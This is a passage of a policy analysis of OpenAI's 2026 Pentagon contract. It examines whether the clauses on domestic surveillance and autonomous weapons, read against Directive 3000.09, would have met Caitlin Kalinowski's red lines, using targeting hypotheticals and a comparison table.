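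OpenAI has not addressed each of the critics' objections to the wording. Its announcement of the amendment left out the qualifiers and said that its tools "will not be used to conduct domestic surveillance" of Americans, a much clearer promise than the clause itself. The announcement would be useful evidence of what OpenAI believed it had agreed to, though weaker evidence of what the Pentagon had accepted. OpenAI also relied on its other safeguards and on laws that it said "heavily restrict" domestic surveillance by the Pentagon. It expected to discuss privacy further in a working group of AI companies, cloud providers and officials that the Pentagon planned to convene.

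A Pentagon official told Axios that the new wording proved the dispute with Anthropic "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". This is hard to reconcile with the talks of 27 February, when the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to allow analysis of bulk commercial data on Americans. Three days later it agreed to language that appears to forbid such analysis. It may have changed its mind under public pressure, or it may have expected another supplier to do the analysis. It may also have thought the qualifying words left it free to do the analysis with OpenAI's model, a worrying possibility that nothing in the public record rules out.

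### The surveillance line on 7 March

Almost certainly, nobody had crossed Kalinowski's line under this contract by the day she resigned. OpenAI's models were not yet ready for classified networks in early March, according to Mowshowitz, and Claude was still the only comparable model running on them. The question is therefore whether the contract would have prevented the Pentagon from crossing the line later.

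The March amendment probably would not have prevented every case of surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight. It appears to forbid the clearest violation, in which officials deliberately track Americans using purchased data without a judge's approval. There it goes further than Kalinowski asked, because a court's approval might not make the tracking permissible. But the published terms do not require judicial oversight for using the model on Americans' data. If the Pentagon can describe the surveillance as incidental, or a search as something other than surveillance, the contract does not require it to go to a court. Data collected under Executive Order 12333 is the clearest example, because the law does not require a court's approval either.

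This conclusion depends partly on what Kalinowski meant. If annual approval of a programme counts as judicial oversight, a search under Section 702 does not cross her line and the gap is smaller. Some gap remains because collection under the executive order has no such approval. That collection would fall outside her line only if "surveillance" were defined narrowly enough to exclude incidental collection, which would also make her line weaker.

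The unpublished parts of the contract create more doubt. If they define surveillance to include searches and incidental data, they could close most of the gap, but a narrow definition could weaken even the protection against bought data. Lawfare, a national security law publication, called any analysis "necessarily incomplete" without the full text. OpenAI would probably have published a helpful definition if it had one.

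It is also unclear whether the amendment was in force by 7 March, because its signing date is not public. If the parties had not signed it by then, the February clause was the only published limit on surveillance that bound the Pentagon, and it fell well short of Kalinowski's line. If they had signed, the contract protected Americans against deliberate tracking but still did not guarantee the judicial oversight she wanted.

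## The limits on the use of force compared

When OpenAI amended its contract in March, it left the clause on autonomous weapons unchanged. Anyone who shared Kalinowski's worry about lethal autonomy had to rely on that clause and on OpenAI's technical safeguards.

Everyone in the dispute wanted a human involved when AI helps to kill people, but they gave that human different roles, and a person could fill one without filling the others. Kalinowski objected to lethal autonomy without human "authorization". Anthropic refused to supply weapons that take people "out of the loop entirely". Altman spoke of "human responsibility for the use of force". OpenAI's contract refers to "human control", and the company's July principles refer to "appropriate human judgment".

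### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Most of the contract clause's content comes from Pentagon policy, mainly Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Under the directive, an autonomous weapon selects its own targets once activated, whereas a semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A semi-autonomous weapon's software may still find possible targets, rank them and time the shot.

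A specific group means a particular one, such as one formation of enemy tanks, not a type of tank. So the officer in the earlier example, who sends a drone to destroy any armoured vehicle in a ten-kilometre square within the hour, is using an autonomous weapon, even though the officer chose the place, the time and the kind of target.

The directive's glossary has no category called "fully autonomous", the phrase that Anthropic used and OpenAI responded to. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* noted that the directive's definitions had nonetheless entered the February dispute. The companies and the Pentagon may at times have been arguing about different weapons.

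The central standard is that designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Washington think tank CNAS (2023) noted that the 2023 revision kept this wording from the 2012 original, and that the phrase had been central to the American position in UN talks. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for missing a chance to clarify the ambiguous phrase.

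Other parts of the directive make the phrase somewhat more specific. A weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or get more input from the operator. Operators need training, clear information about what the weapon is doing and a clear way to switch its functions off. The people who authorize or operate it must follow the law of war.

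The directive does not require a person to approve each attack. Under its definition, a weapon that needs such approval is not autonomous. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 version, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

The directive does require a senior review for most autonomous weapons. Three officials must approve a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it before the military puts it into use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the development decision. Emil Michael, who negotiated OpenAI's contract, holds that post, so he would also help decide whether the Pentagon could develop a new autonomous weapon around OpenAI's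 model.

The reviewers check that people can exercise appropriate judgement over the weapon, that its design accounts for risks to anyone who is not a target, and that lawyers have examined it. A substantial change to its algorithms, missions or targets can require another review.

Some weapons skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships by attacking equipment, such as incoming missiles, in sudden or overwhelming attacks
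- supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels in the field by attacking equipment
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, which could include some kinds of jamming

"Supervised" means an operator can stop the weapon before it does unacceptable damage. The exempt weapons must still meet the standard on human judgement and pass testing.

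The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The standard on human judgement still applies after a waiver, but senior officials no longer check whether the weapon meets it.

### How the clause follows the directive

OpenAI's contract bars its model from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Suppose the model, running in a data centre, picks the vehicles for the drone in the ten-kilometre square. The reasoning then goes like this:

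1. The clause forbids this only if some rule requires human control over the choice of vehicles.
2. Congress has not passed a law requiring a person to approve each attack by an autonomous weapon.
3. Pentagon policy requires appropriate human judgement. The officer exercised some by choosing the area, the hour and the type of target.
4. If the reviewers accept that as appropriate, Pentagon policy does not require anyone to approve each vehicle.
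5. The clause therefore does not require it either, and the model may choose what the drone destroys.

OpenAI could object to the second step by arguing that the law of war also counts as law. Human Rights Watch considers human judgement essential for complying with it. If only a person could tell whether an attack in a crowded town would kill too many civilians, the law might require human control there, and the clause would apply. The argument is reasonable, but the Pentagon's lawyers would decide whether to accept it, and the Pentagon has had a procedure for approving autonomous weapons since 2012.

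The clause has two other weak points. It refers to human "control", but the directive's standard is human "judgment", so a hostile lawyer could argue that no Pentagon policy requires human control and that the clause never applies. A court would probably reject this, since the parties must have meant the clause to do something. The word "independently" is a harder problem, because if an officer has set the limits of a mission, the Pentagon can say that the model is carrying out the officer's plan and not directing anything independently.

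On a more favourable reading of the contract, OpenAI could at least treat it as a breach if the Pentagon connected the model to a drone that gave its operators no way to exercise judgement.

Mowshowitz called the directive "little practical barrier". This is right about individual attacks but slightly understates the effect of the senior review, in which several officials must all agree.

Anthropic had met a similar problem in its own talks. According to Mowshowitz, Michael wanted a clause in which the Pentagon promised appropriate human oversight and the ability to override or disable the AI "as appropriate". Anthropic's lawyers saw the last two words as a loophole. If the Pentagon decided that an override was not appropriate, perhaps because an enemy might seize it, it would no longer have to provide one. Mowshowitz thought the two sides had probably found acceptable wording on weapons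 by the end. Still, the episode shows that a supplier can lose a promised safeguard by accepting the word "appropriate" without specifying who decides.

### The revision ordered in June

The directive may change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued in June, required an update by 3 September and requires the Pentagon to review the directive every year. Xinhua, relaying a Washington Post report, wrote that the government had not published a new version by late September.

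This matters for OpenAI because the clause refers to "Department policy" without a date. If the new directive requires less human involvement, the clause will probably forbid less too, and nobody will need to ask OpenAI. A stricter directive would make the clause forbid more.

The memorandum calls for "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command, and it keeps commanders accountable. It does not order the Pentagon to weaken the standard, but it criticises "undue bureaucracy" under earlier administrations, which some officials might take to include the senior review. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth on 12 June to ask how the Pentagon would lower the risks of any revision that shortened testing or reduced human judgement over the use of force.

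American diplomats have resisted a similar rule abroad. On the last day of UN talks in Geneva in September, they and their Russian counterparts pushed to delete several safeguards from a draft text, according to the report Xinhua relayed. One would have had humans review AI-identified targets before a strike. The talks had no legal force, though they could lead to a treaty. Their resistance is weak evidence about the new directive, because governments often refuse to promise other countries what they already do at home. It does suggest the administration would not welcome a rule requiring human review of every target.

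Congress could change the clause's effect by passing a law, since the clause also covers whatever the law requires. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reported that Senator Mark Kelly had added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force. If Congress enacted such a rule, it would give OpenAI's clause some protection against a rewritten directive. How much would depend on the wording, because "ultimate human responsibility", like Altman's phrase, need not mean that a human approves each attack.

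### Whether a model in a data centre can direct a weapon

OpenAI's other argument, which does not depend on the directive, is that its contract covers only a cloud deployment, which "would not permit powering fully autonomous weapons, as this would require edge deployment". An edge deployment puts the model on the drone or vehicle itself. The published clauses do not contain the cloud-only restriction, but Mowshowitz also understood that OpenAI had secured it.

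The argument has some merit. Militaries want autonomous weapons partly because radio links fail, and a drone that depends on a data centre is useless once the enemy jams the signal. Developers who need a weapon to act alone therefore have good reason to run its software on the weapon itself. The Intercept cited an August New York Times report on fully autonomous drones whose software ran on Nvidia chips, presumably aboard the drones.

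However, the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon depends on whether an operator intervenes, not on where the computer is. For example, a drone could circle over a valley and send pictures to a data centre, where OpenAI's model picks out a missile launcher and returns its position. The drone's ordinary guidance system could then fly it into the launcher without any person having chosen the target or approved the strike. OpenAI's model would have selected the target even though it never ran on the drone.

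*Defining Autonomy*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, argues that the Pentagon should update its official definition to treat the software "kill chain", the sequence that runs from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. The proposal is awkward for OpenAI because it implies that the most important software need not be on the weapon. It also suggests that the present definition may not clearly cover such software. The Pentagon could then argue that a model in a data centre is not part of an autonomous weapon and that the contract clause does not apply.

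Anthropic apparently gave the restriction little weight. According to Mowshowitz, the company thought a model of this kind would always run in the cloud anyway. If so, the restriction ruled out something the Pentagon had no plans to do.

One possible reply from OpenAI is that a remote model would respond too slowly. If the model takes five seconds to receive a picture and answer, a vehicle driving at 40 kilometres an hour has moved about 55 metres, and a missile flying at 800 metres a second has travelled four kilometres. A remote model is therefore a poor choice for shooting down missiles. But a parked launcher does not move, and a simple tracker on the drone could follow the vehicle once the model had picked it out.

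The risk of a lost connection is a better reply, at least against an enemy with good jamming equipment. It matters less if the model chooses the drone's targets before launch, because the connection then has to work only until takeoff.

People might also notice an autonomous weapon being developed, because somebody has to write and test the software that connects the model to the weapon. A new autonomous weapon would normally go through the senior review, and the OpenAI engineers working inside the military might see the project under way. This is probably OpenAI's best protection, since it doesn't depend on what the enemy does. It is less reliable if the Pentagon starts with a system in which an officer approves every target and later removes the approval step. That could be a small change in software that OpenAI didn't write. The directive would still require a senior review, unless the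 deputy secretary waived it.

The safety stack is the last safeguard, but it usually can't detect whether an officer will check the model's answer. Refusals have also become riskier for OpenAI since the June memorandum, which restricts a supplier's power to disable or degrade a model. If officials decide that this covers trained refusals, they must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year.

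The restriction to data centres rules out one important case, a drone that carries OpenAI's model and keeps seeking targets after it loses contact. It also makes very fast attacks impractical. But a remote model could still choose slow or stationary targets, so OpenAI went too far when it wrote that it was confident its models could not power autonomous weapons under the deal. Cyberattacks are another gap, because the directive does not cover autonomous cyber weapons at all and a model can run one from a data centre as easily as from anywhere else.

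### Four cases

These cases test what each text would allow if an OpenAI or Anthropic model did the work:

- Approved list: The model ranks 20 possible targets. An officer studies the evidence on each one before approving an attack.
- Rapid approvals: The model suggests 300 targets in an hour, and one officer approves all of them. That leaves 12 seconds for each.
- Area drone: An officer sends the drone to the ten-kilometre square for an hour, and the model picks the vehicles to destroy.
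- Missile defence: A ship's defences fire automatically at incoming missiles while a sailor watches and can stop them. A remote model would be too slow for this, but the case is a useful test of the wording.

| Text | Approved list | Rapid approvals | Area drone | Missile defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Allowed without senior review, because an operator selects the targets | Unclear, because the officer selects the targets but may not be exercising "appropriate" judgement | Allowed after senior review or a waiver | Allowed without senior review, because it is a supervised defence against equipment |
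| Kalinowski's line | Allowed | Allowed if formal approval is enough | Forbidden if a person must authorize each attack; allowed if authorizing the mission is enough | Allowed, because destroying a missile need not kill anyone |
| Anthropic's exception | Allowed | Probably allowed, because a person is still in the loop | Probably forbidden, because the machine selects and attacks by itself | Probably allowed, because the sailor is not out of the loop "entirely" |
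| Altman's phrase | Allowed | Allowed, because the officer is responsible | Allowed, if the officer who sent the drone answers for what it does | Allowed, if the ship's commander answers for it |
| OpenAI's contract clause | Allowed | Probably allowed, because the officer makes the decisions | Probably allowed, because no rule requires approval of each attack | Allowed, because Pentagon policy permits it |
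| OpenAI's July principles | Allowed, but OpenAI would examine the use closely | Probably forbidden, if the officer has no time to assess the suggestions | Allowed, if people made informed decisions about the limits | Probably allowed, on the same condition |

The approved list is acceptable under all of the texts, and the Pentagon probably expects to use these models mostly this way. The dispute is about cases where the officer has less time or a smaller part in the decision.

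Missile defence gives OpenAI a good argument for making its contract's limit on autonomous weapons conditional. The company's public red line, no use "to direct autonomous weapons systems", would forbid a defence that the Pentagon considers routine enough to exempt from senior review. A sailor who had to approve each shot might act too late to save the ship. But the parties could have exempted defensive systems by name, as the directive does, instead of allowing any autonomous weapon that Pentagon policy allows.

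Altman's phrase is the weakest limit in the table because it rules out none of the four cases. Armies already hold commanders responsible for the weapons they use.

Only the July principles deal directly with rapid approvals. In them, OpenAI requires judgement that is "meaningful in practice, not merely formal", and warns that reviewers may defer to a system or "lack the bandwidth" to assess its output. An officer with 12 seconds for each target fits that description. Anthropic's exception is less helpful here, despite the company's worries about reliability, because a person who approves everything is still in the loop.

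Anthropic's exception is much stricter on the area drone than the July principles are. In February, OpenAI claimed to share Anthropic's red line on autonomous weapons, but in July it accepted weapons that choose their own targets within limits set by humans. In September, its spokesperson repeated the unqualified promise not to direct autonomous weapons. That promise is consistent with the July position only if OpenAI uses "autonomous weapons" more narrowly than the directive does, and OpenAI does not appear to have published a definition.

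### Authorizing an attack or authorizing a mission

OpenAI came closest to answering Kalinowski when it wrote in the July document that appropriate human judgement "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action".

The sentence almost certainly covers attacks, although "discrete system action" could by itself mean something as small as a turn of a drone's rudder, which no one expects an officer to approve. OpenAI goes on to list what humans do have to decide: the type of target, how long and over what area the system may operate, and the other constraints on its use. The officer with the area drone has made all of these decisions, and OpenAI does not add that someone must approve the individual strikes.

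If Kalinowski meant that a person must authorize each attack, the July principles conflict with her red line. Under those principles, OpenAI could support the drone's use even if it destroyed six vehicles in an hour without anyone deciding to destroy those six. Giving the officer better information beforehand would not remove the conflict, because on this reading she objects that no one makes a decision about each vehicle.

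If Kalinowski meant that a person must authorize the conditions of use, there may be no conflict. OpenAI uses her word too when it rules out systems that select and attack targets without "appropriate levels of human authorization and human-defined operational parameters". An officer who understands the drone, knows who is in the square and sets a short time limit has arguably given the authorization she wanted.

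The directive offers some support for this looser meaning. It refers to people who "authorize the use of" autonomous weapons, which treats authorization as a decision to use the weapon rather than approval of each shot. But Kalinowski was writing a short post for the public, and many of her readers would have taken "lethal autonomy without human authorization" to mean a machine that decides for itself whom to kill, which describes the area drone fairly well.

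The looser meaning would also make her line weak. An officer nearly always orders a mission, so the line would forbid little beyond a weapon that nobody had sent. It would not require the officer to know much about the area or to set a time limit. OpenAI now expects both, so its July principles would be stricter than her line. But the February contract is what binds the Pentagon, and its published text still contains no such conditions.
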